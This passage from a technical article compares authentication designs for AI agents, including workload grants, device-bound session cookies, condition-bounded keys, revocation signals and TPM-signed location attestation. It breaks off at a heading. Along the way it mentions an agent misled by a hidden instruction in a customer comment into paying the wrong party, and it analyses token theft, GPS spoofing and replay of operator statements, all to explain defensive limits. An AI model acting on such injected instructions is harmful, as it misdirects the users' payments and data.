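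AIMS is still unfinished. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the IETF's working group on workload identity has taken it up. The paper also compares AIMS with several competing proposals for agent authorization, including two that were developed independently and are both called AAuth.

### Anthropic's Workload Authorization Grant

In December 2026 Anthropic began supporting a related design, the Workload Authorization Grant (WAG), for agents that run on its platform and use other companies' services. *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a public beta for Claude Tag, which works in Slack channels, and a private beta for Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents.

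*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) addresses a different problem from Google's. Carleton writes that companies now create agents for each channel or project, and that the people who create them usually can't issue credentials for the services the agents use. The agents end up sharing one credential, so a service can't identify which of them acted. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, wrote the August draft as a narrower version of AIMS for this situation.

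An administrator first registers the agent platform with the outside service's authorization server, once, and decides which kinds of agent get which permissions. No secret changes hands, because the authorization server can look up the platform's public keys. When an agent needs access, the platform signs a short statement about it. For the refund agent this might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://shop.agents.platform.example",
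  "sub": "wimse://shop.agents.platform.example/agent/7f3d9a2e",
  "aud": ["https://auth.example.com"],
  "iat": 1796130000,
  "exp": 1796130300,
  "jti": "b81f6c0e-52d7-4a39-8e15-0c7d94ab2f63",
  "name": "Refund agent",
  "groups": ["refunds"],
  "ctx": "channel:C0123456789"
}
```

"iss" identifies the platform's issuer for this customer, and "sub" is a permanent identifier for the agent. "ctx" identifies the setting in which the agent works, in this example a chat channel. The authorization server checks the signature and returns an access token. It must accept an agent that is new to it if the administrator has approved the platform. The statement is valid for five minutes, as in Carleton's own example. The authorization server may not issue a refresh token.

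Anthropic's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) describes giving each agent "its own short-lived credential". The credential names one agent, but in the August draft the agent has no key to prove that the credential belongs to it. Carleton describes the grant as a bearer credential and leaves proof of possession for future work. In the simplest deployment, a thief who copied the grant could exchange it for an access token during the grant's five-minute lifetime. The service would issue its usual kind of access token, which is often another bearer token.

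The grant would have limited several of the 2025 thefts, because the thieves would have found short-lived tokens instead of permanent keys. But a thief could still use a stolen token from anywhere until it expired. Google's default policy prevents this unless the token's key leaks too. The August draft also leaves attestation of the agent's runtime out of scope, so the service has to rely on the platform to identify the calling agent.

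WAG's advantage is that services outside the agent's platform can adopt it by changing only their authorization server. Anthropic reports that Datadog and PostHog already accept the grants, and that CVS Health uses them to connect agents to its internal tools. Pogorelec reports that engineers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Ping Identity and Defakto submitted the proposal to the IETF.

### Which of them record a person

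None of these designs requires a person's approval for a particular action. They differ in whether they record a person at all.

| Design | Person on record | What that person agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Google Agent Identity, agent acting for itself | None; the logs show only the agent | Nothing specific to the request |
| Google Agent Identity, agent acting for a user | The user, alongside the agent | That the agent may use the user's account |
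| AIMS, agent acting for a user | The user who delegated authority | The delegation |
| Workload Authorization Grant | None; Carleton leaves acting for a user out of scope | Nothing specific to the request; an administrator approved the platform in advance |

Google's logs can record a user who did not approve what the agent did. The shop's manager might have connected the agent to an account in March. When the agent uses that account on 1 December, the logs can record both the manager and the agent, even if the manager has not seen the batch of refunds.

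Developers can add an approval step themselves. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes an agent on Agent Runtime that uses its own identity to query BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, but cannot use that identity to send email. The application's backend sends the email after approval. But the mail service can't check that approval unless the backend passes on some evidence of it.

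## Chrome's device-bound sessions and condition-bounded keys: limiting device and time

Google's Agent Identity covers agents that run on Google's servers and have their own credentials. Many agents instead work inside a web browser where a person has already logged in. After login, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a short string that the browser sends back with every later request. An ordinary session cookie is a bearer token, so a thief who copies it can get into the account without the password or passkey. Malware known as infostealers collects cookies for this purpose.

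Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is a protocol that ties a session to the computer where the person logged in. Google designed it with help from Microsoft. It became generally available in Chrome on Windows on 28 May 2026, according to Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). It is on by default for Google's own accounts, and administrators cannot turn it off. Other websites have to add support themselves.

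Suppose the payment service also has a website. The manager at the online shop logs in to it with Chrome on a Windows laptop, and an agent in the browser issues the refunds there.

### Registration and renewal

W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), the draft standard, requires a website to add two addresses, one for registering a session and one for renewing it. The exchange goes like this:

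1. The manager logs in. The website's response contains the usual session cookie and a header that invites the browser to register.
2. Chrome has the laptop's TPM create a key pair for this session only. It signs the website's challenge with the private key, which stays in the chip, and sends the result and the public key to the registration address.
3. The website checks the signature and stores the public key. It returns a second cookie that lasts a few minutes, with instructions on where to renew it and which pages require it.
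4. When that cookie is about to expire, or has expired and a page needs it, Chrome contacts the renewal address. The website replies with error 403 and a new challenge. Chrome has the TPM sign the challenge, and the website returns a new cookie.

Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials*, gives examples of the messages. The invitation in step 1 and the challenge in step 4 look like this:

```
Secure-Session-Registration: (ES256); path="/dbsc/register"; challenge="abc123"
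Secure-Session-Challenge: "def456"; id="9c2b7f3e1a"
```

"ES256" is the signature algorithm, and "id" identifies the session. If the website sends the next challenge ahead of time, renewal takes one round trip instead of two.

DBSC requires a signature only when the short-lived cookie is renewed, whereas DPoP requires one with every request. Between renewals the cookie is still a bearer token, and a thief can use a copy until it expires. One reason for this compromise is that TPMs sign slowly. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer* gives Chrome's measurements of TPMs on users' machines, where a signature took 200 milliseconds at the median and 600 at the 95th percentile. At 200 milliseconds each, a TPM could sign only five requests a second, and a single web page often makes dozens of requests.

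The other reason is that most of the website can stay as it is. Its pages still check cookies, and only the login and the two new addresses handle keys. W3C's architecture group objected to having the browser manage the renewals and preferred a lower-level design. In the *Intent to Ship* discussion (Chromestatus, 2026), a Google developer replied that companies with many applications behind one login could not rewrite them all.

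### What the website learns about the key

The website receives no attestation. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, explain that Chrome sends only the session's public key and proof that it holds the private key, so that websites cannot use DBSC to track people. A permanent device identifier would let a website recognize the same laptop across accounts. Without attestation, however, the website has to trust the browser about where the key is. Helme notes in *Introducing dbsc.dev* that the server cannot tell whether the key is in a TPM.

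The payment service can therefore verify that whoever renews the session holds the key registered for it, but not that the key belongs to a laptop the shop owns or that the laptop is free of malware. Malware already on the laptop when the manager logs in could register its own key, which would give the thief the session from the start. It might also block the registration, in which case the website would treat the browser as one that does not support DBSC and accept the ordinary cookie.

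W3C's explainer describes an extension for companies, DBSC(E), that would prevent a false registration by linking the session key to a key the device already had. Ackerman and colleagues list a similar feature among their future plans.

Google used an early version of DBSC on its own accounts for about a year. Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for the protected sessions, but they give no figure and do not explain how Google measured it, so nobody outside Google can judge the size of the effect. The claim is plausible because DBSC directly blocks the usual method of theft. However, a comparison with unprotected sessions could mislead, because the protected ones are on computers with a working TPM and thieves may have moved to easier targets.

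### Malware and agents in the logged-in browser

According to W3C's explainer, malware on the laptop can still have the TPM sign challenges and so keep collecting fresh cookies. DBSC is meant to end this access soon after someone removes the malware. W3C also expects abuse on the person's own machine to be easier to detect than abuse from a thief's computer.

A short infection can still give a thief lasting access if the malware logs in again. Many websites let people log in through another company, such as Google, often without a password if they already have a session there. The malware can go through this login unseen, bind the new session to a key it made and send that key to the thief. W3C's solution is for the website to require the same key that protects the person's session with the login company. Ackerman and colleagues were still developing this in April 2026.

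An agent in the manager's browser can use every session open there, including email and banking, and a thief who copied the browser's cookies could use those sessions too. DBSC limits the theft by making the bound cookies useless on other devices within minutes. It does not separate the agent from the manager, because the agent's requests carry the same cookies and the same key renews them. The payment service therefore cannot distinguish a refund the manager clicked from one the agent clicked, even if a customer's comment has misled the agent.

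Only separate controls can catch that. Google describes such controls for Chrome's own agent, which may read or act only on websites that another component has approved as relevant to the task. Web pages cannot influence that component directly. This check would probably block a hidden instruction to open the manager's email, but it might allow an instruction to pay the wrong customer, because the payment website is relevant to the task.

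If an agent runs in a browser on someone else's server and uses cookies copied from the manager's laptop, DBSC will also cut off its access to bound sessions when the short-lived cookies expire, just as it would for a thief. The manager would have to log in again in the remote browser. That new session might not be bound to a device, because Chrome so far supports DBSC on Windows and macOS, while servers commonly run Linux. DBSC also protects only cookies, not the API keys and OAuth tokens that agents hold outside the browser.

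### How much of the web it covers

Chrome is still the only browser with DBSC. TechSpot's *Chrome's new security feature could make stolen session cookies virtually useless* (2026) reported in August that only some Chrome users had it. W3C's 2025 explainer estimated that about 60% of Chrome's Windows users had suitable hardware.

Report URI, a web security service founded by Scott Helme, is one of the first companies outside Google to use DBSC in production. Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, reports that the company has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September 2026 and that 67.7% of active sessions are bound. Its customers are mostly developers and security professionals, so an ordinary shop would probably see a different share. Web frameworks are only beginning to support DBSC. Balliauw (2026), in *Device Bound Session Credentials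 in ASP.NET Core*, describes an experimental version in .NET 11.

A website can also lose the binding without its operators noticing. Helme, in *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, describes how this happened at Report URI, which at first stored each public key with the rest of the session's data. After a login, Chrome registered the key while loading the next page, and the page load sometimes overwrote the new key with an older copy of the session data. The website then found no key, treated the browser as one that didn't support DBSC and accepted the ordinary cookie. The logs showed only successful registrations. Logins through another company often failed to bind too, because Chrome sent the registration without the login cookie and did not retry.

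### A key that stops working when conditions fail

DBSC limits how long a thief can use a stolen cookie by making it expire every few minutes. A July 2026 proposal from the security vendor WinMagic, *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity*, drops the fixed expiry. Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary (2026) observe that operators replace keys frequently because software can copy them. They argue that if hardware stores the key and uses it only when certain conditions are met, the key cannot be copied and frequent replacement serves no purpose.

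The proposal, an Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF's workload identity group, covers programs that connect by mutual TLS. The conditions for using a key might include approved software, an encrypted disk or a valid authorization. For example, a TPM could allow the refund server's key to sign only while the TPM's registers hold the values for the approved software. If someone restarts the server at 14:10 with altered software, the values differ, and the server cannot complete its next TLS handshake, without anyone having to send the payment service a revocation message.

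Before it accepts the credential, the payment service or a verifier acting for it makes five checks:

1. **Authority:** an issuer that the service trusts, or the service's own enrolment record, authorizes this server.
2. **Instance:** the server at the other end of the connection proves that it holds the registered key.
3. **Condition:** evidence shows that the hardware allows the key to sign only under the expected conditions.
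4. **Freshness:** that evidence is recent enough for the service's policy.
5. **Failure:** if any check fails, or evidence is missing or inconsistent, the service refuses the connection or request.

The method relies mainly on the condition check. Once the service has good evidence of the rule that governs the key, each new TLS signature shows both that the server has the key and that the conditions hold at that moment. Without such evidence, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues write, the condition "is only an assertion". The service does not have to contact the issuer, so the method can work on isolated networks.

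This protection depends on how well the server observes its own state. The hardware protects the key, but software measures most of the conditions. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues accept that a very deep compromise could falsify those measurements. A shallower compromise may be enough in practice. If the agent loads a poisoned package after start-up and nothing measures it, the key will keep working for the malware.

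The draft has several other limits:

- **Open connections survive.** The server uses its key when it opens a connection and not again while the connection lasts. If a condition fails at 14:10, a connection opened at 14:05 can still carry refunds. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues suggest limiting how long connections may last, having an outside signal close them, or both.
- **Virtual TPMs can be copied.** Most cloud servers are virtual machines, and their TPM is software run by the host. A snapshot or clone of the machine may include the TPM's contents, and with them the key. The platform has to tie the virtual TPM to one machine and prevent anyone from restoring an old state.
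- **Absent users need advance approval.** When a person and an agent share a computer, the computer can confirm that the person is there as the agent acts. If the manager approves the refunds and leaves for a meeting, the agent needs a permission that covers the absence. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues concede that such a permission is weaker and more like a token, and recommend keeping it short and narrow.
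- **Some programs start and stop too often.** The draft excludes very short-lived programs that share a machine's hardware, because a hardware signature for each connection would slow them down too much.

The draft also covers only who is connecting. A healthy server's key still works at 14:31, after the manager's approval has ended, and a misled agent passes all five checks. The payment service therefore needs a separate statement of what the manager approved and when that approval ends.

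### What a shorter life buys

The benefit of an expiry time depends on when the theft happens. If a thief is equally likely to copy a token at any moment in its life of L minutes, the time left is on average

(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2

A thief can therefore use a stolen one-hour token for 30 minutes on average, and a five-minute token for 2.5 minutes. By the same arithmetic, someone who copied the private key of Google Cloud's 24-hour agent certificate could use it for an average of twelve hours. Report URI uses a five-minute cookie, according to its help pages.

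The advantage grows if the thief needs time before using the token. If that delay is d minutes, and d is less than L, the average usable time is (L − d)²/2L. A thief who takes three minutes to sort through the stolen data has, on average, about 27 minutes with the one-hour token but only 24 seconds with the five-minute one, which has already expired in three cases out of five. Malware that watches the browser gets much more usable time than average because it can copy each cookie as soon as it arrives.

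Short lives have costs. The figures below assume tokens in constant use, renewed only when they expire and issued at evenly spread times.

| | One-hour token | Five-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Average time left after a theft | 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Renewals a day for one session | 24 | 288 |
| Renewals a second for 10,000 sessions | 2.8 | 33 |
| Share of its life lost if the service's clock is a minute fast | 1.7% | 20% |
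| Tokens that expire during a ten-minute outage of the issuer | 17% | All |

The renewal load is modest for a large website, though each renewal may take two requests. The TPM, the chip that signs renewals, is a tighter constraint. A session renewed every five minutes around the clock needs 288 signatures a day, which take just under a minute in total at 200 milliseconds each. But all the programs on a computer share one TPM, and Chrome limits how often a session may use it. When Helme built a demonstration website, this limit prevented cookie lifetimes below three minutes. Signing errors are a smaller problem, since Chrome's measured rate of 0.001% would mean about one failure a year for such a session.

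A slow renewal can also look like theft. At Report URI, a renewal once took 1,235 milliseconds. Chrome sent another request 205 milliseconds after the renewal began, using the old cookie because the new one had not arrived. The website treated the old cookie as stolen and logged the user out. This error almost never appeared on the developers' own machines, where a renewal took a few milliseconds. Report URI now accepts the old cookie until its original expiry time.

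Clock differences matter most when one company issues the token and another checks it. If the payment service's clock is a minute behind, a thief can use a stolen five-minute token for an extra minute. DBSC mostly avoids this problem because the same website issues the cookie, checks it and supplies the challenge that shows a signature is fresh. The website must still enforce the expiry itself, because the lifetime written on a cookie is only an instruction to the browser, which a thief can ignore.

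The most serious drawback is that an issuer outage stops agents from working. After five minutes without renewals, every five-minute token has expired and all the agents that depend on them stop. When Chrome can't renew a short-lived cookie, it sends requests without it. In Google's developer guide, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Rubery suggests keeping a second, long-lived cookie so that the website can tell an outage from a visitor who never logged in. If the website also accepts that cookie for payments, it is relying on a bearer token again until the outage ends. Chrome can add a header explaining why it skipped a renewal, but a thief could send the same header.

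For refunds, a shorter token lifetime seems worth it, because a customer can wait ten minutes for a refund more easily than the shop can recover a stolen payment. An agent that controls a factory or a hospital system might need a longer lifetime. Condition-bounded keys avoid this choice if their conditions are reliable, since they need neither frequent renewals nor a working issuer. But a connection can stay open after a condition fails, so connections still need a time limit. If the operator closes every connection after an hour, a connection stays open for an average of 30 minutes after the failure, which is also how long a stolen one-hour token stays valid on average after the theft.

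### Revoking a token before it expires

A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time cannot detect that an administrator has since disabled the account. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives the example of Azure DevOps, a service for software developers, which could take up to an hour to detect that a company had deleted a user. The service could query the token's issuer about every request, but each request would depend on the issuer being up. Alternatively, the issuer can notify the service when something changes.

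The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) standardizes these notices. The OpenID Foundation approved it in September 2025, together with the Shared Signals Framework, which delivers the messages (OpenID Foundation, 2025). *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) is intended for "human or robotic users", so it can cover agents. The *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (OpenID Foundation, 2026) sets out three main uses: reporting that a session has been revoked, that a credential has changed, or that a device has started or stopped meeting a company's security rules.

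For the refund agent, the payment service would first subscribe to events from the authorization server. If an administrator ends the agent's session at 14:10, the authorization server sends the payment service a signed message identifying the session and the type of event. The payment service checks the signature and refuses the agent's next request, even though the token does not expire until 14:30. It can also close the agent's open connections, which a condition-bounded key cannot do by itself.

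Microsoft has run a system based on CAEP since 2020, at first as a preview, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Because events can end access early, Microsoft issues tokens that last up to 28 hours, instead of the default one hour, to programs that support the system. It maintains that this does not weaken security. Graslie agrees in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, arguing that a short-lived token that nobody can revoke before its renewal is worse than a longer-lived one that can be revoked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) is more doubtful that longer lifetimes are good.

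The best protection depends on whether anyone notices the theft. If a company detects it after ten minutes and a revocation signal takes five more to take effect, the thief has at most fifteen minutes, whatever the token's expiry time. If nobody notices, a 28-hour token stolen at a random moment leaves the thief 14 hours on average. The thief at Trigger.dev had about seventeen hours before anyone noticed. A signal helps most when the company itself makes the change, for example by dismissing an employee or shutting down an agent. A short token lifetime or a bound key protects better against unnoticed theft. Microsoft also offers device-bound tokens, which companies can combine with the signals.

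Coverage is also uneven. Graslie notes that Outlook and Teams handle these revocations on all platforms, but Office in the browser does not. Agents would often use software accounts. For these, Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft can cut off access to its Graph interface within minutes, but only for supported programs that request the feature.

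Nguyen-Huu and colleagues rely on signals such as CAEP for every change that the machine cannot detect, including a withdrawn permission. If a signal never arrives, a one-hour token still expires within the hour, but a condition-bounded credential with no expiry date would keep working as long as the server stayed healthy. An operator would therefore be wise to set an expiry date anyway.

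## Proving where the agent runs: the IETF location attestation draft

Keys and expiry times can limit a credential to one device for half an hour, but they don't show where the device is. The usual way to find out is to look up the location of the caller's IP address. Krishnan (2025), in *Modernizing Workload Security*, explains that this is unreliable because a network provider can use an address from one region anywhere in the world, and a VPN hides the caller's real address. Wi-Fi location is also unreliable, because people can move an access point.

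Companies may need to know where an agent runs for legal reasons as well as for security. The IETF's *Zero-Trust Sovereign AI*, a slide presentation of the same proposal, gives the example of a bank that runs an AI model in a Spanish cloud and keeps the decryption keys on its own premises there. Bound tokens would stop a thief abroad from requesting those keys, but a misconfigured cloud could still start the bank's own program in the wrong region.

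The proposal has since become the *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (V-PEA) (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026). It combines evidence about a machine's software and location in one statement signed by the machine's TPM. The version of 13 June 2026 is an individual draft, which means it has been submitted to the IETF but no working group has adopted it.

### From a sensor reading to a decision

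Suppose the refund server in Frankfurt has a satellite navigation receiver with an antenna on the roof. The server also runs identity software, which obtains credentials for the other programs on the machine. The draft calls this software the "Workload Identity Agent", but it is not an AI agent. The authorization server requires proof that the refund server is in Frankfurt.

Just before 14:05 the authorization server creates a nonce and gives it to the verifier, which passes it to the refund server. The identity software reads the receiver's position, 50.1109° north and 8.6821° east, with an accuracy of 12 metres. It then computes three hashes:

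```
sensor hash   = SHA-256(TPM public key ‖ receiver serial number ‖ receiver class)

location hash = SHA-256({"accuracy":12,"lat":50.1109,"lon":8.6821})

sealed value  = SHA-256({TPM public key, sensor hash, location hash,
                         privacy mode, nonce, time, software digest})
```

The software digest is the hash of the identity software's program file. The privacy mode is "none" in this example, so the coordinates travel in plain form. The TPM signs the sealed value together with the registers that record what the machine started. The server sends the verifier this bundle, with shortened, illustrative values:

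```
{
  "lah-bundle": {
    "tpm-ak": "-----BEGIN PUBLIC KEY-----...",
    "geolocation-id-hash": "f0Zr2m...",
    "geolocation-proof-hash": "Qk81xT...",
    "privacy-technique": "none",
    "geolocation-payload": {
      "lat": 50.1109, "lon": 8.6821, "accuracy": 12
    },
    "nonce": "9sLw0c...",
    "timestamp": 1796130290,
    "target-environment-image-digest": "a41c9e...",
    "tpm-quote-seal": "ARoAAQ..."
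  }
}
```

The last field is the TPM's signed report, known as a quote. Krishnan and colleagues require the verifier to check it in six steps:

1. Decode the quote from text into bytes.
2. Parse the bytes into the TPM's standard structure.
3. Confirm that the structure is a quote and not another kind of TPM statement.
4. Recompute the sealed value from the seven fields in the bundle.
5. Compare the result with the value inside the quote.
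6. Verify the signature with the TPM public key in the bundle.

If someone attaches yesterday's location hash to today's nonce, step 5 fails. But the six steps show only that the bundle is consistent and was signed with the key it contains. A forger could make a key in software, invent every field and pass all six steps. The verifier must also confirm that the key belongs to a genuine TPM that the shop has registered. Other rules in the draft cover the nonce, the age of the timestamp, and the approved values for the registers and the software digest.

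Step 4 uses the location hash from the bundle, not the coordinates, so the verifier also needs to hash the coordinates and check that the result matches that hash. Otherwise, someone could alter the coordinates in transit without invalidating the signature.

The verifier can now check whether the reading falls inside the shop's approved zone. If the zone runs from 50.00° to 50.25° north and from 8.45° to 8.85° east, the reading is about 12 km inside the nearest edge, so an error of 12 metres makes no difference. The verifier reports whether the machine, the identity software and the location passed, how fresh the evidence is, and how much to trust the location. This receiver combines several satellite systems and rejects sudden jumps in position, which puts it at "medium", the second of four trust levels. The shop requires medium trust for refunds, so the authorization server issues a token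 that expires at 14:30.

### A genuine signature on a false reading

The TPM signs whatever the sensor reports, whether or not it is correct. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and forbid verifiers from treating the TPM's signature alone as evidence of a correct location. The signature shows that an approved machine handled the reading, but not that the radio signals reaching the antenna were genuine.

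Software computes the sensor hash from a serial number, so the hash identifies the receiver that the server claims to use but doesn't show whether that receiver is plugged in. The draft leaves that to outside evidence, such as a hardware inventory. Krishnan proposed in 2025 to check about every five minutes whether anyone had removed a sensor or swapped a SIM card, and noted that this works only where a company owns and manages the machines. The draft's reference implementation can also take the location from a configuration file, in which case the TPM signs whatever location an administrator typed.

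Many servers have no location sensor, and satellite signals rarely reach the inside of a data centre. The draft lets a few machines with sensors stand in for a whole cluster but postpones the question of how the others prove they are nearby. In a public cloud, the location typically comes from the provider's own statement about its region, which is much the same evidence as the "europe-west3" in the name of Google's refund agent.

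An attacker can try to deceive any location sensor. A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Most civil signals carry no authentication, so someone with a software-controlled radio can transmit imitations. Comparing GPS with Europe's Galileo and the Russian and Chinese systems makes the deception harder, because the attacker has to fake all of them consistently.

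These defences assume that the receiver's owner wants to know its true location, as a ship's captain does. A server's owner may instead want to misreport it. For example, a hosting company might sell space in Frankfurt but secretly use cheaper machines in Oslo. In *Secure Location Verification*, Becker, Lo and colleagues attribute the rare use of location in security partly to the lack of a worldwide verification method, and examine authenticated satellite signals as a candidate.

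### Authenticated signals, and the missing GPS GAIA

Galileo already authenticates part of its civil signal through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). It lets a receiver check that the navigation data, such as the satellites' orbits, came from Galileo. Space War's *Military Space News* (2025) reported in July that the EU's space agency had activated the service.

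OSNMA does not authenticate the signal arrival times that the receiver uses to calculate distances. An attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with slightly different delays may be able to shift the calculated position while the data remains valid. According to *Testing Galileo SAS with Encrypted Signal in Space*, a second Galileo service that authenticates the distances is still in development.

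Krishnan and colleagues also write that "GPS GAIA offers equivalent protection for GPS III signals". GPS III is the newest generation of GPS satellites in orbit. Official GPS documents from 2026 do not support the claim:

- Stevenson (2026), in *Global Positioning System (GPS) Public Interface Control Working Group (ICWG)*, lists the features of GPS III, including better accuracy, more power and a fourth civil signal. The list has no civil signal authentication, and GAIA is not among the presentation's acronyms. The features listed for the next generation, due in mid-2028 at the earliest, do not include it either.
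- Mediate (2026), in *GPS Operations / Modernization Update*, describes only one civil signal as fully operational, the old L1 C/A signal, and does not mention authentication.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What the Space Force Is Eyeing for Its Future GPS Enterprise* describes the newest satellites' stronger protection against spoofing alongside their more powerful military signals, so that protection may not extend to civil signals. A verifier should treat civil GPS as unauthenticated and not assign a higher trust level for GAIA.

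The closest real project is Chimera. The US Air Force's research laboratory designed it to authenticate both the orbit data and the distances, and chose an experimental satellite, NTS-3, to test it (AFRL, 2019). Cole and Shah (2026) write in *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package* that an adapted version is proposed for a future GPS service.

Chimera hides small marks in the part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. A secret key determines where the satellite places the marks. The receiver records the signal, and shortly afterwards the operator publishes a signed copy of the key, which the receiver uses to check that the marks are in the right places. A forger could not have known those places before the key was published. On NTS-3, the fast version of Chimera changes keys every 1.5 or 6 seconds. The receiver needs its own clock,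 accurate to within half that period. Otherwise a forger could wait for the key, then use it to build a fake signal with a false time.

Even this would not stop a dishonest owner from relaying genuine signals. For each satellite i, the receiver measures

distance = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where x is the antenna's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. Suppose the owner puts the antenna in Frankfurt and sends the raw signal over fibre to a receiver in Oslo. The journey adds the same delay d to every signal:

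distance = |x − sᵢ| + c·(b + d)

The receiver can't distinguish the delay d from an error in its own clock, so it calculates the antenna's position in Frankfurt and treats d as clock error. Oslo is about 1,100 km away, so d is at least 5.5 milliseconds, far less than the 3 seconds of clock error that Chimera's six-second keys allow. A very precise independent clock would reveal the delay, but the owner controls that clock too.

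### Mobile networks and the four trust levels

A mobile operator can also locate a machine that has a modem and a SIM card. If the modem reports which base station it is using, a fake base station can make that report wrong. Krishnan and colleagues therefore recommend CAMARA, a set of shared interfaces to operators' networks, through which the operator supplies a location from its own infrastructure. Attackers with access to the signalling systems that connect operators may still be able to falsify that location, and a hacked or coerced operator can sign a false one, so the draft treats the operator's location as supporting evidence rather than proof.

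The draft suggests four trust levels as an example that verifiers can adapt. The last column shows an attack that each would probably miss.

| Trust level | Evidence | Attack that could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One unauthenticated satellite reading | A nearby transmitter imitates the satellites |
| Medium | Several satellite systems with checks for anomalies, or the operator's location alone | A transmitter imitates all the systems consistently, or the operator signs a false location |
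| High | Authenticated satellite signals, or medium satellite evidence plus the operator's location | The owner relays genuine satellite signals; where the operator's location is also needed, the owner moves the modem too |
| Highest | Authenticated satellite signals, the operator's location and checks for anomalies | The owner puts the antenna and modem in Frankfurt and the server elsewhere |

Krishnan and colleagues base the upper levels on two independent channels, because an attacker would have to fake both at once. This argument is sound for an outsider but weak for the owner, who could put an antenna and a modem in one box in Frankfurt and connect it to a server in Oslo. To prevent this, someone would have to inspect the hardware, or the manufacturer would have to build the sensor and the TPM into one tamper-resistant unit.

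### What the mobile operator does not sign

When the coordinates are sent in plain form, the operator signs only the latitude, longitude and accuracy, not the nonce, the time, the TPM's key or the modem's identity. The TPM's signature does not cover the operator's, so only the coordinates link the two signatures.

This allows an old statement to pass as new. For example, the server's owner could save the operator's statement on Monday, while the server is in Frankfurt, and move the server to Oslo on Tuesday. If the owner can feed Monday's coordinates to the identity software, the TPM signs them with Tuesday's nonce, and the operator's signature from Monday still matches. A statement about another device at the same coordinates would also match. The draft requires fresh evidence from the TPM, but the operator's statement contains nothing that shows how old it is.

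The operator could stop this replay by signing the nonce and a hash of the TPM's key along with the coordinates. The verifier could also stop it by querying the operator directly about the registered SIM card, instead of relying on a statement that the server supplies. Neither fix would show that the modem and the server are in the same place.

### Which software the draft checks

The software digest in the bundle covers the identity software, not the refund agent. Krishnan and colleagues leave the link between the two to other drafts. If a poisoned package changes the refund agent at 14:10, the digest stays the same and the next location check succeeds, as it would if the agent had been misled.

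The location check also happens when the authorization server issues the credential, not each time the agent uses it. A certificate can carry the result in a field that software must understand to accept the certificate, so an older service cannot ignore the restriction. But if malware can copy the certificate's private key, a thief in Oslo can present a certificate that places its holder in Frankfurt. In Krishnan's 2025 design, the identity software creates each program's private key and gives it to the program, so malware with the agent's privileges could probably copy it.

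The machine's location also doesn't limit where its data goes. The refund agent can run in Frankfurt and still send customers' records to another continent, so a company that must keep data in one country would also have to restrict the agent's outgoing connections.

### From a polygon to a jurisdiction

V-PEA can show that a machine is inside a polygon on a map, but laws apply to jurisdictions, and the draft does not explain how to match polygons to jurisdictions. It quotes a 2018 rule of India's central bank that payment data must be stored "in a system only in India". To enforce that rule with V-PEA, someone has to draw India as a polygon, including its disputed borders, and keep it up to date. Krishnan and colleagues leave open who should maintain such a map and with what authority. A separate draft defines how a verifier can report a country or city, but not how it should decide which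 one applies.

For the refund server this is easy, because all of Frankfurt is in Germany. It is harder near a border or in places like Büsingen, a German village that is surrounded by Switzerland and belongs to the Swiss customs area. The right polygon there depends on which law is at issue. A court elsewhere may also have jurisdiction over the company that runs the server, and location evidence cannot establish whether it does.

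### Measuring distance by delay

A verifier can also estimate distance from the time a machine takes to reply, without relying on the machine's own sensor. No signal travels faster than light. If a reply arrives t seconds after the question, the responder can be no further away than

d = c·t / 2

For a round trip of 1 millisecond, this gives 150 km. Light in fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the distance to about 100 km. A circle of 100 km around a measuring station in Frankfurt lies entirely in Germany, while one of 150 km reaches into France. A careful verifier would use the larger circle, because a microwave link carries signals through the air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum.

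A responder can add delay to seem further away but cannot remove it to seem closer. If a box in Frankfurt forwards each question to a server in Oslo, the extra round trip takes at least 7 milliseconds, or about 11 in fibre, so the server fails a test with a 1-millisecond limit. The box can make the server seem closer only if it can answer by itself, and any box can answer an ordinary network ping because a ping doesn't require a secret.

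The answer therefore has to depend on a key that exists only in the server, but the TPM signs too slowly. In the 200 milliseconds that a typical signature takes, light could travel 30,000 km and back, which is farther than the distance between any two places on Earth. Ordinary software can sign in time, but the owner could copy its key to the box in Frankfurt. A TEE is more promising, because it runs on the main processor and can sign in a fraction of a millisecond while protecting the key. Every tenth of a millisecond still adds 15 km to the circle's radius.

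Cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay, so an honest server in Frankfurt might also fail a strict test. Several measuring stations could narrow down the location, provided nobody has moved them. V-PEA does not yet include delay measurements. Krishnan and colleagues mention one project that proposes them, SovCert, but say it appears to be the work of a single organization without broad review. They give no accuracy figures and leave defences against relays and moved stations to later drafts. A company would need to test the method on machines at known locations before relying on it.

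### Hiding the coordinates

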